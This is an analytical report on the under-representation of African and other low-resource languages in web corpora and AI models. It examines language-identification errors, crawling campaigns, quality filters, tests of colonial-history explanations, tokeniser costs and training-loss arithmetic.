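Data Science for Social Impact writes that the biggest general-purpose AI models score about 24 points below specialised tools on this test. That gap comes from a different comparison, for which Ortiz Suarez and colleagues pooled a sample from all six of their test sets, including Bibles. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID, a specialised tool, scored 90.6. The pooling favours GlotLID, and GPT-5 dates from 2025.

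CommonLID probably overstates how well the programs perform. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing programs to find pages for the annotators, because a random sample of the web would have contained almost nothing in rare languages. Text that those programs could not recognise therefore had little chance of entering the test. Some volunteers ran out of pages to label in their own language.

With precision and recall in hand, a count can be corrected:

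estimated true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a program labels 10,000 pages as Kirundi. Speakers read a sample and find that 60% of the labels are right, and the program is known to find half of all Kirundi text. The estimated number of Kirundi pages is then 10,000 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 12,000. The original count was close only because the 4,000 wrongly labelled pages largely offset the 6,000 Kirundi pages that the program missed. Reading a few hundred labelled pages is enough to estimate precision, the share of labels that are right. Recall, the share of all Kirundi pages that the program finds, is much harder to estimate because it requires pages that the program missed.

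For a rare language, precision can be very low even when a classifier seldom errs. In the main comparison by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID mislabeled an average of 0.02% of other text as a given African language. At that rate, a crawl of 2.3 billion pages would yield 460,000 false pages for each language, while Kinyarwanda's entire share of such a crawl is about 69,000 pages. Corpus builders therefore set stricter thresholds for rare languages, which also discards some genuine text.

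Different thresholds and filters produce different corpora from much the same web. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gives token counts for three such corpora. Igbo has 56% more tokens than Yoruba in FineWeb2 but only 1% more in WURA, a corpus of African languages. A claim that one language is better represented than another should hold in more than one corpus.

### Finding where the text went missing

Researchers looking for missing text should start with websites that speakers of the language already know, because a list of labelled pages doesn't show which pages it omits. They can then check for each kind of loss separately.

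| What happened to the text | How to check |
|---|---|
| It was never online | Ask speakers, publishers and libraries what exists, and search for it |
| The crawler never collected it | Look up known sites in Common Crawl's public index |
| Software mislabelled it | Compare the software's labels with those of speakers |
| A filter removed it | Run the filters on known pages and note which rule rejects each one |

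A crawler begins with a list of addresses, called seeds, and follows links from page to page. It cannot visit everything, and it may never reach a site that few pages link to. In October 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English for addresses to add to its seeds. By September 2025, 67 people had supplied more than 4,700, according to Common Crawl.

In the AfirkaLLM team's own campaign, 85 contributors in 19 countries chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for a crawl. Data Science for Social Impact reports that the crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, which it calls a 38-fold expansion in African domains. Pages in African languages rose by 343,000, with gains of 279% for Setswana, 259% for Sango and 160% for Luganda.

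After the rise, the total was about 1.3 million pages (0.057% of 2.30 billion), an increase of roughly 35%. Even if all of them came from the 15,561 domains, they would be less than 5% of the pages the crawler collected there. The rest must be in English, French or other languages outside the count, or in African languages that the software did not recognise. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, of which CLD2 detects 28 in the archive by the lab's count, or 29 by the researcher's post.

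It is uncertain how much of the increase the campaign caused. In the post, the researcher says only that they believe such projects contributed. Common Crawl was also adding its own seeds over the same period, and a single comparison of two crawls cannot separate the effects. A better test would compare growth in the 34 languages with growth in African languages that received no seeds.

The results still support the view that some "missing" text was already online. But sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people, so African languages would need about 260 times their present share to reach a corpus ratio of 1. Better crawling can greatly expand the corpus of a language with a few thousand known pages, but it can increase the continent's total only slightly.

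### The AfirkaLLM corpus

The team next searched the enlarged crawl for usable text. It shortlisted 892,000 pages and kept the 109,062 on which GlotLID and AfroLID, a program built for African languages, agreed about the language. This rule favours precision over recall. AfroLID's F1 score was only 43.5 on the 23 CommonLID languages it covers, so many of the rejected pages may well have been genuine.

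Most of the corpus came from existing collections, including FineWeb2, WURA, Wikipedia and the HPLT corpora that Burchell and colleagues described. The team removed roughly 9 million documents that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates from a total of about 26.6 million, leaving 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. The amount of distinct text is probably smaller, because several of the collections draw on the same crawls and removing exact duplicates doesn't catch copies of a page that differ slightly.

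Afrikaans and Swahili together make up about half of the tokens in the corpus, and the five largest languages account for two-thirds. At the other end, 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. Together they make up about 0.1% of the corpus, an average of about 108,000 tokens per language, which is less text than an English New Testament. Eighty-six of them have fewer than 10,000 tokens.

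Swahili's 18.8% is split between two language codes, so searching for only one would undercount it. That leaves roughly 30% for Afrikaans, which grew out of the Dutch of colonial settlers and has about 7 million native speakers. Afrikaans has about 800 tokens per native speaker, while Swahili has 33 to 49 per speaker. A total for "African languages" doesn't show this difference.

### Quality filters for text

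Most of the raw web is poor training material, such as spam, menus, product lists and garbled text. Developers commonly remove it with rules, which reject pages for measurable faults such as being too short or repetitive, and with classifiers, which score pages by their resemblance to text the developers consider good. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Pages that more closely resembled those chosen sources were more likely to stay in the corpus.

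Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a reconstruction of that classifier in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They ran it on articles from US high school newspapers, which are the same type of text by writers of similar age. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary prizes, so the classifier measured style more than the worth of the text.

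Lucy and colleagues then tried ten filters on a page from each of their websites. Five scored quality by how closely a page resembled sources such as Wikipedia, one used rules and four detected English. The quality classifiers acted much like topic filters. For example, a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit gave high scores to news and software sites and low scores to estate agents' sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

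Geography mattered most for the programs that detect English. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pages, the detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This was partly because many of the Asian sites were product catalogues, but Asian pages still scored lowest after controlling for topic. Some contained local names that the software mistook for another language. Others were bilingual, and a filter that expects one language per page penalises them.

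The study found no significant relation between a country's scores and its national income, which is evidence against explaining the differences by wealth alone. It covers only pages that an earlier filter had accepted as English, and it tests each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in sequence. It is solid evidence that filters for English can remove English written outside the main English-speaking countries, but it does not show how much was removed from any particular model's corpus.

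Filtering rules written for English can work less well in other languages. One widely copied set, from Google DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, requires a page to contain at least two words from a list that includes "the", "of" and "with". Almost no page in Yoruba would pass. Current multilingual pipelines avoid this by adapting the rules to each language. FineWeb2 sorts text by language with GlotLID, then filters each language using its own list of common words and thresholds based on its own statistics. For low-resource languages, it also checks that documents contain words distinctive of the language, to remove the mislabelled pages that are common in data for rare languages.

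*DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a 2,282-language corpus cleaned by anomaly detection instead of fixed thresholds. The software measures features of each document and removes documents that look unusual. This suits languages for which nobody has worked out sensible thresholds. But where most documents are scripture, the software could remove a page of jokes or football news as an anomaly.

These methods remove an obvious bias against languages other than English, but their builders judge them mainly by the resulting models' benchmark scores. Gururangan and colleagues asked whose writing a filter keeps, and that question still has no comparable answer for most African and Asian languages. Answering it would require pages whose authors are known in each language, which Lucy and colleagues had for English.

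### Filters for images

Models that connect pictures with language learn from images and their captions, usually taken from web pages. Developers often keep only English captions. They may also score how well each caption matches its picture with an existing model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and discard the pairs with low scores. CLIP was trained mostly on English captions, so it can give a low score to a good caption in another language or to a picture of something rare in its training data. Lucy and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, who found that this kind of filter removed data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

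In *No Filter* (2024), Angéline Pouget and colleagues measured the effect of the English-only rule. They trained some models on English image-caption pairs, some on pairs in all languages, and some on the same worldwide pairs with the captions translated into English. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests made up largely of Western images, but worse at recognising landmarks from around the world and household objects from poorer homes. The worldwide images helped even with translated captions, which indicates that the rule removes useful images as well as other languages.

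A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have concluded that the rule was an improvement. Pouget and colleagues also found that models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs kept much of their cultural knowledge and did about as well on the standard tests.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Xiao Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs barely improved results on Western-centred tests, but helped more on tests of cultural diversity and in low-resource languages. Filtering the data with CLIP, which usually raises scores on standard tests, reduced the data's cultural diversity.

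The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest one, so a culture's share of the data was about the same at every size and only the number of examples changed. Measuring only that share would not have revealed the improvement. An audit should also report absolute counts, because a model may need a certain number of pictures of a thing to learn it, whatever fraction of the corpus they make up.

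### Corpora that outsiders cannot inspect

The leading AI companies do not publish the corpora they use to train their models. Lucy and colleagues say that the documentation of prominent commercial models is often too thin to reconstruct their data filters. Researchers therefore have to study open corpora and Common Crawl instead.

Some evidence suggests that public corpora such as Common Crawl are reasonable substitutes for closed ones. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models, many of them commercial, by having each translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. A language's translation quality closely followed the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). A similar skew in the closed corpora would explain this result, but so could the extra attention that large languages get in post-training.

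Common Crawl is least reliable as a substitute for a closed model's training data when the language is rare. Companies can buy books and newspapers, commission new text, generate it with other models or upsample what they have, and a few million extra tokens could multiply the supply of a language that has only 100,000. For a closed model, a ratio computed from Common Crawl is an estimate of what the developer started with. Only the developer can supply the number of tokens in each language that the model was trained on after filtering and upsampling.

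## Testing whether colonial history explains the gap

Corpus ratios are low across much of Africa and of South and Southeast Asia, and European powers once ruled most of both regions. They are also poorer than Europe, came online later and often conduct official business in languages that few people speak at home. Each of these facts could explain why the web has so little text in Kinyarwanda or Tagalog.

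### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial rule | Of two languages that were alike before colonisation, the one whose speakers came under colonial rule has less text today | Uncolonised languages with equally thin records |
| Number of speakers | Text grows with the number of speakers, wherever they live | Large languages with little text |
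| Present wealth | Languages of richer people have more text | Rich communities with little text in their language |
| Internet access | Text in a language grows once its speakers are online | Newly connected speakers who write in another language |
| Official status | Languages of schools, courts and ministries have more text | Official languages with little text |
| Late literacy | Languages whose speakers learned to read late have less text, whoever ruled them | Languages with long-standing mass literacy but little text |

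Several of these explanations can be true together, and colonial rule may have worked through the others. If colonial rule left a country poor, and poor countries publish less, then wealth is a step between colonial rule and the missing text. A researcher who compares only countries of equal present wealth would remove part of the effect she wants to measure. But if the country was already poor, and its poverty made it both easier to conquer and slower to publish, a researcher who left wealth out would wrongly attribute the difference to colonial rule. Telling these cases apart requires figures for wealth before colonisation, and most studies have only present-day ones.

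### Speaker numbers and wealth

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, counted the papers about each language at major natural language processing conferences. The approximate GDP of a language's users predicted this count with substantially less error than the number of users did. Because languages with more users tend to have larger economies behind them, the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Paper counts also measure researchers' attention rather than the amount of text in a language.

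Colonial history alone does not easily explain Thai and Amharic. In the same paper, Blasi and colleagues give both, along with Bambara, Bengali and Yoruba, as examples of languages with many speakers but poor language technology. Thailand was never a colony, and Italy held Ethiopia, where Amharic is the main language of government, only from 1936 to 1941. Amharic also has a written tradition many centuries old. But Ethiopia is poor, and most Ethiopians could not read until recently, so Amharic fits the explanations based on wealth and late literacy.

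Wealth is a weaker predictor of differences in model performance between dialects of one language. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) reports that GDP had only a small effect on performance, and that the effect varied too much between models for GDP to be a consistent predictor.

### Khanna and Li's "Invisible Giants"

Khanna and Li make the broadest case for a colonial explanation. They gave each of 7,613 living languages a vitality score and a digitality score. The vitality score combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely the language passes from parents to children and how much institutional support it has. The digitality score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a catalogue of language archives and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Khanna and Li used the two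 scores to sort the languages into four groups.

| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

The shares add up to 102%, which is more than rounding can explain. Khanna and Li define "high" as above the median, but the table puts 60% of the languages in the two high-vitality groups, and no more than half can be above the median. In their charts the dividing lines are at zero on each standardised score, so they may have split the languages there instead.

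The cut-off matters because Khanna and Li describe the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, but only about 400 languages have even one million. About half of all languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers, so a language with 30,000 speakers and a good rating for transmission could easily score above the median. They also call the group "collectively spoken by millions of individuals", which is true but a much weaker claim.

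Khanna and Li argue that if digitality simply reflected speaker numbers, the languages would lie along a diagonal line on their chart. The languages don't, which is good evidence that speaker numbers are not the whole explanation. But differences in wealth, internet access or literacy would also move languages off the line. The colonial interpretation is based on a map in which much of Africa appears under-represented and much of Europe over-represented, and a map of household income would look similar. Khanna and Li did not record which languages' speakers had lived under colonial rule, by whom or for how long, so they cannot estimate the effect of that rule. They acknowledge that they cannot answer causal questions with data from a single point in time.

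### Official languages and the break at rank 116

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, using archived copies of the site from 2020 to 2025. Their count shows where developers put effort but doesn't measure how well the models work.

The number of models falls with a language's rank roughly as a power law, but the decline becomes steeper near rank 116, held by Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Among higher-ranked languages, the exponent is 0.89, so a language at twice the rank number has a little over half as many models. Among lower-ranked languages, the exponent is 1.69, and doubling the rank number leaves less than a third as many. Nearly all the languages ranked above the break are official languages of states or international bodies.

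That pattern favours official status as an explanation, but Occhini and colleagues noticed it by looking at which languages fell on each side of the break. A direct test would also count the official languages below the break. Official status is itself tied to colonial history, as Senegal's choice of French shows.

Occhini and colleagues also computed a Gini coefficient of 0.910, where 0 would mean that every language had the same number of models and a value close to 1 that a single language had them all. Many models list dozens of languages that they barely cover, so they repeated the calculation using only models and datasets that cover one language each. The coefficient rose to 0.966. Concentration this extreme doesn't show what caused it, because a small early lead can grow by itself when developers build on existing work.

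Speaker numbers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, on logarithmic scales). The slope was 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers had about twice as many models. The calculation covers only the 1,732 languages with at least one model and leaves out the other 4,271, about 70% of the sample.

By that slope, Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, should have nearly five times as many models as Breton, with about 200,000, but the two have the same number. Occhini and colleagues also flag languages that fall far below the line, including Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers and ten models, and Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh with about 13 million speakers and one model. Their cut-off would flag roughly one language in twenty even if the scatter around the line were random, so being flagged does not by itself show that anything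 unusual happened to a language.

A further regression tested many possible predictors at once, and four had clear effects: whether the language has a Bible translation, its number of speakers, and the amount of material in two collections, one of translated text and one of speech. Having a Bible translation had the largest coefficient. This fits the evidence that missionaries' choices still shape which languages software supports, but a Bible translation is a poor measure of colonial rule because Breton and Finnish also have one, and translators have produced many others since former colonies became independent. Some multilingual speech models also cover a language because someone recorded its New Testament, so a translation can add directly to the language's count of models.

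Official status was not among the four, despite the break at rank 116. One possible reason is that governments and international bodies produce much of the world's translated text. If official status increases the number of models by increasing the supply of text, a regression that also includes the supply of text will hide the effect of official status. A regression could hide the effect of colonial rule in the same way, but Occhini and colleagues did not include colonial rule in theirs.

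They did find that a combined measure of internet use, education and human development predicted the number of models independently of existing AI resources. This supports wealth, access and schooling as a group of explanations, but doesn't show which of them matters.

### Wu Chinese, Breton and the languages of rich countries

Wu, the group of Chinese varieties that includes Shanghainese, has about 80 million speakers and only ten models. Its speakers live in one of the richest parts of China and are mostly online, so poverty and poor internet access are unlikely causes. Foreign powers controlled districts of Shanghai for about a century, but they did not stop people from writing Wu. Schools and government use Standard Chinese, and Wu speakers mostly write in it too. Moroccan Arabic is in a similar position. Occhini and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to developers' preference for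 standard or prestigious varieties.

European minority languages show that official neglect need not be permanent. French schools long punished children for speaking Breton, and Nordic governments pressed Sámi children to give up their languages. Yet three Sámi languages are among those with the most models for their size, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Some writers call the treatment of Bretons and Sámi internal colonialism, which would make these languages evidence that later investment can offset colonial damage. If the term doesn't fit, they show that states also suppress languages outside colonies.

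Enthusiasm also affects which languages get translation systems. Microsoft released one for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Igbo, Somali and Cantonese had none.

The colonial explanation also applies in the United States and Australia, where a lack of national wealth cannot be the reason for the gap. At least one model exists for 14% of the languages of the United States and 6.8% of those of Australia, compared with 14.7% in Nigeria. Most of the uncovered languages in the two richer countries are Indigenous, and many have very few speakers, so a regression would attribute much of the gap to speaker numbers. But those numbers are partly a result of colonial rule, because settlers, epidemics and boarding schools reduced them.

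### A chain from empire to tokeniser

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, quantified past intervention and tested a causal chain from it to present-day software. The study compares scripts, such as Cherokee or Arabic, rather than languages. Its outcome is the number of tokens a tokeniser uses per written character, expressed as a ratio with English in Latin letters set at 1. Tokenisers have few ready-made tokens for scripts that are rare in their training text. Across 45 scripts, the ratio ranged from 1 to 31.7, with a median of 8.6.

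The highest figure is for Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalaya. Fukui concludes that a query in Limbu costs 31.7 times as much as the same query in English. That overstates the difference, because a Limbu character often represents a whole syllable, so a message needs fewer characters.

Fukui proposed that imperial intervention reduced the number of speakers, which reduced the amount of web text, which in turn raised the token cost. Mediation analysis tests such a chain by estimating each link and multiplying the estimates to get the indirect effect. The direct effect is any relation between intervention and token cost that remains among scripts with the same number of speakers and amount of web text.

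| Relation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| More intervention → number of speakers | −0.68 |
| More speakers → amount of web text | +1.08 |
| More web text → token cost | −0.40 |
| Indirect effect (the product of the three) | +0.29 |
| Direct effect | −0.22 |

The direct effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.39). Fukui takes this to mean that empire affects tokenisers only through populations and text. But 45 scripts are too few to show that there is no direct effect. Judging from the p-value, the data are compatible with a direct effect anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, a range that would include the whole indirect effect.

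The direct and indirect effects also have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Their sum is about 0.07, excluding any routes that skip a link. Scripts with a history of heavier intervention therefore needed hardly any more tokens overall. Fukui likewise reports a correlation near zero between intervention and a broader index of digital support. The evidence for the chain therefore depends entirely on the calculation that separates the two effects.

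That calculation is fragile. Fukui drew 10,000 random samples from the 45 scripts, allowing repeats, and estimated the indirect effect in each. The simplest 95% interval from these estimates runs from 0.006 to 0.756, which just excludes zero, but an interval corrected for skew runs from −0.044 to 0.667, which includes it. Leaving out Coptic lowers the estimate from 0.29 to 0.20, and leaving out Grantha raises it to 0.47. Coptic survives mainly in the liturgy of Egypt's Coptic Church, and Grantha is a south Indian script for Sanskrit, so it is unclear how many "speakers" either should have. Fukui describes the evidence for the chain as suggestive rather than confirmatory.

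To check whether present wealth could explain the result, Fukui added GDP per person to the analysis. The link between web text and token cost weakened only slightly, from −0.40 to −0.36, and adding a measure of human development had a similar effect. However, Fukui added these controls only to that link, where wealth was least likely to matter, because a tokeniser learns from text regardless of who paid for it. Wealth is much more likely to affect how much text a given number of speakers put online, but Fukui did not test this.

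The measure of intervention is also broader than colonial rule. *A molecular clock for writing systems* (Fukui, 2026) scores 300 scripts from 0 (natural transmission) to 5 (complete replacement of the earlier script). The accompanying classification includes religious conversion, government reform and scripts invented after contact with another people's writing. It lists only seven of the 300 scripts as colonial impositions.

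Comparing scripts leaves out most of the languages at issue. Igbo, Yoruba, Wolof, Swahili and modern Javanese are normally written in Latin letters, so they share a single data point with English, for the script that needs the fewest tokens in the study. Even a reliable result for the 45 scripts would do little to explain why Igbo has less text than Breton.

In a separate comparison, Fukui found that tokenisers had no learned tokens for 14 of 16 scripts that imperial powers had destroyed, compared with 44% of the 281 scripts in that analysis. But people rarely write web pages in an extinct script, however it died out, so it would be fairer to compare these scripts with other extinct ones.

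### Errors that four model families share

Fukui also asked models from four companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of the 300 scripts, such as whether people write it from right to left. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the questions correctly, according to Fukui's answer key. They tended to go wrong on the same kinds of question, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across the ten features. On 172 of the 3,000 questions, all four gave the same wrong answer.

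In 137 of those cases, the models credited a script with a feature that it lacks according to the key, and 75 of these errors concerned religion. Fukui's explanation is that the web contains many outsiders' descriptions of unfamiliar scripts as ancient or sacred, and that all four models learned from them. Without the religion questions, 62 errors added a feature and 35 missed one, a weaker imbalance in the same direction.

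Some of the shared errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. The key lists Arabic and hiragana, one of the Japanese syllabaries, as scripts that do not use diacritics. But Arabic has optional marks for short vowels, and two small strokes turn the hiragana for *ka* into *ga*, so the models' "yes" is defensible in both cases. The key also lists the Mongolian script as not religious, although people have used it to copy many Buddhist texts, and Fukui concedes that a historian of religion could reasonably disagree. Claude helped code the key, and two people independently checked a sample of 40 scripts.

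Shared errors are reasonable evidence that models from different companies learn similar things from similar text. But they do not show whether colonial history caused those errors, because models trained on a common source would share errors whatever had shaped that source.

### Who takes part in building the models

In *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) studied people rather than text. They took about 58,000 research papers, inferred the authors' countries from email addresses and institutions, and compared samples from different stages of the work.

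| Stage | Share from Africa and South America combined |
|---|---|
| Internet users | 16.4% |
| Papers on datasets | 2.7% |
| Papers on modelling | 0.6% |
| Papers on deployment | 0% |

Held and colleagues conclude that inequality along colonial lines grows as the field builds on its own earlier work. The drop from internet users to researchers is so large that no plausible error in the method could remove it. The later steps are less certain. The dataset papers all come from one conference series, which a European association organises and had held outside Europe only once. The modelling papers are those with a phrase such as "our model" in the abstract. The deployment sample has only 97 papers, none of them by Africans or South Americans. If they wrote 0.6% of all such papers, a sample that small would contain none of theirs more than half the time, so their absence does not show a further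 decline.

The method also assigns a Nigerian researcher at an American university to the United States, and it misses work published outside the field's main international venues. The amount missed can be substantial. Blasi and colleagues report that a single Japanese conference published 396 papers in 2020.

A region's share of research papers does not always match the amount of text in its languages. South Americans wrote only 0.33% of the modelling papers, yet most of them speak Spanish or Portuguese, which have plenty of training data. China's share rose from about 3.5% of the dataset papers to 29.4% of the modelling papers, although foreign powers had occupied parts of the country into the 1940s. Heavy investment in research is a more likely reason for that rise than China's colonial history. Held and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence of who decides what to build than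 of why a language has little text.

### Theories of coloniality and their critics

Theorists of coloniality mostly ask who holds power over technology, and few try to estimate how colonial rule affected the amount of written text. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, describe coloniality as the patterns of power that survive colonialism and continue to shape work, culture and knowledge. They use "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms extend those patterns, for example by influencing who receives resources. In their account, technology companies can resemble a metropole, the centre of an empire, with users and civil society at the periphery.

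In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) apply Aníbal Quijano's account of colonial power to the AI industry. Quijano, a Peruvian sociologist, argued that colonial power operated through control of the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge, and that this control outlasted the empires. The AI industry's stable, well-paid jobs are mostly in Western technology hubs, while workers in poorer countries do much of the insecure, low-paid data labelling. Muldoon and Wu also argue that the industry presents Western knowledge as universal and pushes alternatives aside.

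Mohamed and colleagues draw on dependency theory, which traces the present poverty of many countries to their colonial past. If that theory is right, showing that wealth predicts the amount of text does not refute the colonial explanation, because colonial rule acted through wealth. The argument still needs evidence that colonial rule made a particular country poorer than it would otherwise have been. Without that evidence, any result would fit the theory, including a finding that colonial rule had no effect once the analysis accounted for wealth.

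The theorists disagree about geography. According to Muldoon and Wu, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" to mean the capture of personal data for profit. Couldry and Mejias see this happening everywhere, mainly to the benefit of elites in the United States and China, and say that divisions between North and South no longer matter in the same way. If they are right, there is little reason to expect today's gaps to follow the borders of old empires. Muldoon and Wu also report Mumford's 2022 objection that theories of data colonialism neglect a central concern of decolonial thought, the false claim that European knowledge is universal.

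Mohamed and colleagues warn that decolonial theory's contrast between metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to "West and the rest", and that theorists who tell grand stories of injustice can end up speaking for the people they describe. They recommend combining the theory with economic analysis and history. Wu Chinese and Breton are good examples of why that is necessary, since dividing the world in two would misplace both languages.

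### Evidence that would separate the explanations

None of these studies includes the basic facts of colonial rule (who ruled, for how long and in which language they ran the schools) alongside the rival explanations. Historians have already recorded most of those facts, so researchers could add them to Occhini and colleagues' data. The analysis should use estimates of pre-colonial population, literacy and wealth where they exist. It should also report results with and without present-day wealth, because the difference would indicate how much of any colonial effect could have passed through wealth.

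A sharper test compares speakers of the same language across a border, such as Hausa speakers in Nigeria and Niger. If colonial school policy still matters, Hausa speakers near the border should write less Hausa per literate adult in Niger than in Nigeria, even where incomes are similar. The researcher would have to count text by the writer's location, and would still need to separate the effects of colonial policy from those of the two governments' policies since 1960.

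Countries that escaped colonial rule, such as Ethiopia and Thailand, provide another test. If Amharic and Thai have as little text as the languages of colonised neighbours with similar incomes and literacy, colonial rule becomes a less likely explanation for the gap. There are few such countries, so any estimate would be imprecise.

Dates can rule out causes that came too late to explain the gap. Library catalogues list books by language and year, so a researcher could count new Javanese titles in each decade before and after 1945. A sharp fall once Indonesian became the state language would suggest that its official status was a cause, while a low count throughout the Dutch period would suggest an earlier cause. The researcher would have to allow for books that the libraries never collected.

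The spread of mobile internet in Senegal could test whether poor access explains the shortage of Wolof text. If Wolof text grows in step with the number of new users as coverage reaches more districts, poor access was holding it back. If the new users write mainly in French, the language of schooling is the more likely cause.

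## Why training underweights rare languages and facts

A language's share of the corpus determines how much of its text a model is trained on, but not how well the model learns from that text. Several steps in building a model favour whatever occurs often, beginning with building the tokeniser before training starts. Some of the resulting disadvantages shrink as models grow, but others remain because the text needed to remove them does not exist.

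### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. In the simplest version, the program starts with single letters as its tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

Suppose the sample has 21 words: "the" ten times, "then" five times, "he" four times and the Swahili word *maji* (water) twice. The first three merges are:

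| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 19 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 15 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 5 | then |

If the developer stops here, each English word is one token and *maji* is still four. Three more merges would make *maji* a single token too, but its pairs occur only twice, and the program merges more common pairs first. In a real sample, the program would merge a great many English strings before *maji*, and the vocabulary has a fixed size. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists vocabularies of about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 4.

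Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any script. The usual encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, three for a character of the Ethiopic script used for Amharic, and four for a letter of Adlam. Two brothers in Guinea, Ibrahima and Abdoulaye Barry, devised Adlam in the late 1980s to write Fulani, a language spoken across West Africa. If the tokeniser's training sample contained almost no Adlam, it will have learned no merges to combine that script's bytes into longer tokens, and every letter will take four tokens. A five-letter Adlam word then takes twenty tokens, while a common English word such as "the" takes one.

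A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has room for Adlam, since fewer than a hundred merges would give every letter its own token. Adlam is left out because the program ranks pairs by frequency alone, so those places go to the less common strings of languages with a great deal of text.

### What extra tokens cost

Somide calculated the ratio of tokens per word in 20 African languages to tokens per word in English, mainly by running about 2,000 professionally translated sentences through 11 tokenisers. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median ratio was 1.88. The ratio was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for text in N'Ko, a script that the Guinean writer Solomana Kanté created in 1949 for Bambara and related languages. N'Ko is the closest case to Adlam in the study.

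AI companies usually charge developers by the token, so at these rates a service that costs $100 to run in English would cost $740 in Amharic. Answers also take longer, because a model generates one token at a time. The context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once, also holds less text. In Amharic, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as 17,000 tokens would in English.

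These figures are too high for languages whose words carry more meaning. "I love you" is one word in Zulu, *ngiyakuthanda*. If a tokeniser split it into five tokens and the English into three, the per-word premium would be 5, but the Zulu speaker would pay only about 1.7 times as much (5 ÷ 3). Somide acknowledges that counting words works poorly for such languages and also reports tokens per character and per byte. Since the sentences are translations of each other, comparing their total token counts would give the price difference directly.

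Newer tokenisers have reduced the premium. The mean across the African languages was 3.31 with GPT-4's tokeniser and 2.38 with Gemma 4's, the best in the study.

Splitting words into many tokens may also make a language harder to learn. A training run of a given number of tokens covers less text, and the model has to combine pieces that mean little by themselves. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared the accuracy of ten models across languages in five subjects. Having more tokens per word was associated with lower accuracy in all 50 regressions, though the association was statistically significant in only 24. In the 12 that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word.

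According to the paper, languages with little training text also tend to split into more tokens, so lack of data could produce the same pattern. Changing the tokeniser while keeping the text the same would give better evidence. Somide cites work of this kind by Ndomba and colleagues (2025), who found that tokenisers built for one language can outperform multilingual ones on African-language tasks.

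### The arithmetic of average loss

Training reduces the average loss over the whole corpus. If each group g supplies a share p of the tokens, that average is

total loss = Σ p(g) × loss(g)

The table applies this to an invented corpus.

| Group | Share of tokens | Loss | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 90% | 2.0 | 1.800 |
| Other languages | 9.9% | 3.0 | 0.297 |
| Rare language | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.004 |
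| Total | 100% | | 2.101 |

Halving the loss on the rare language, from 4 to 2, would greatly improve the model for its speakers, raising the typical probability of the correct next token from about 2% to 14%. Yet the total loss would fall by only 0.002, to 2.099. Cutting the main language's loss by 1%, from 2.00 to 1.98, would reduce the total by 0.018, nine times as much. An improvement of about 0.1% in the main language's loss, too small for any user to notice, would lower the total as much as halving the loss on the rare one.

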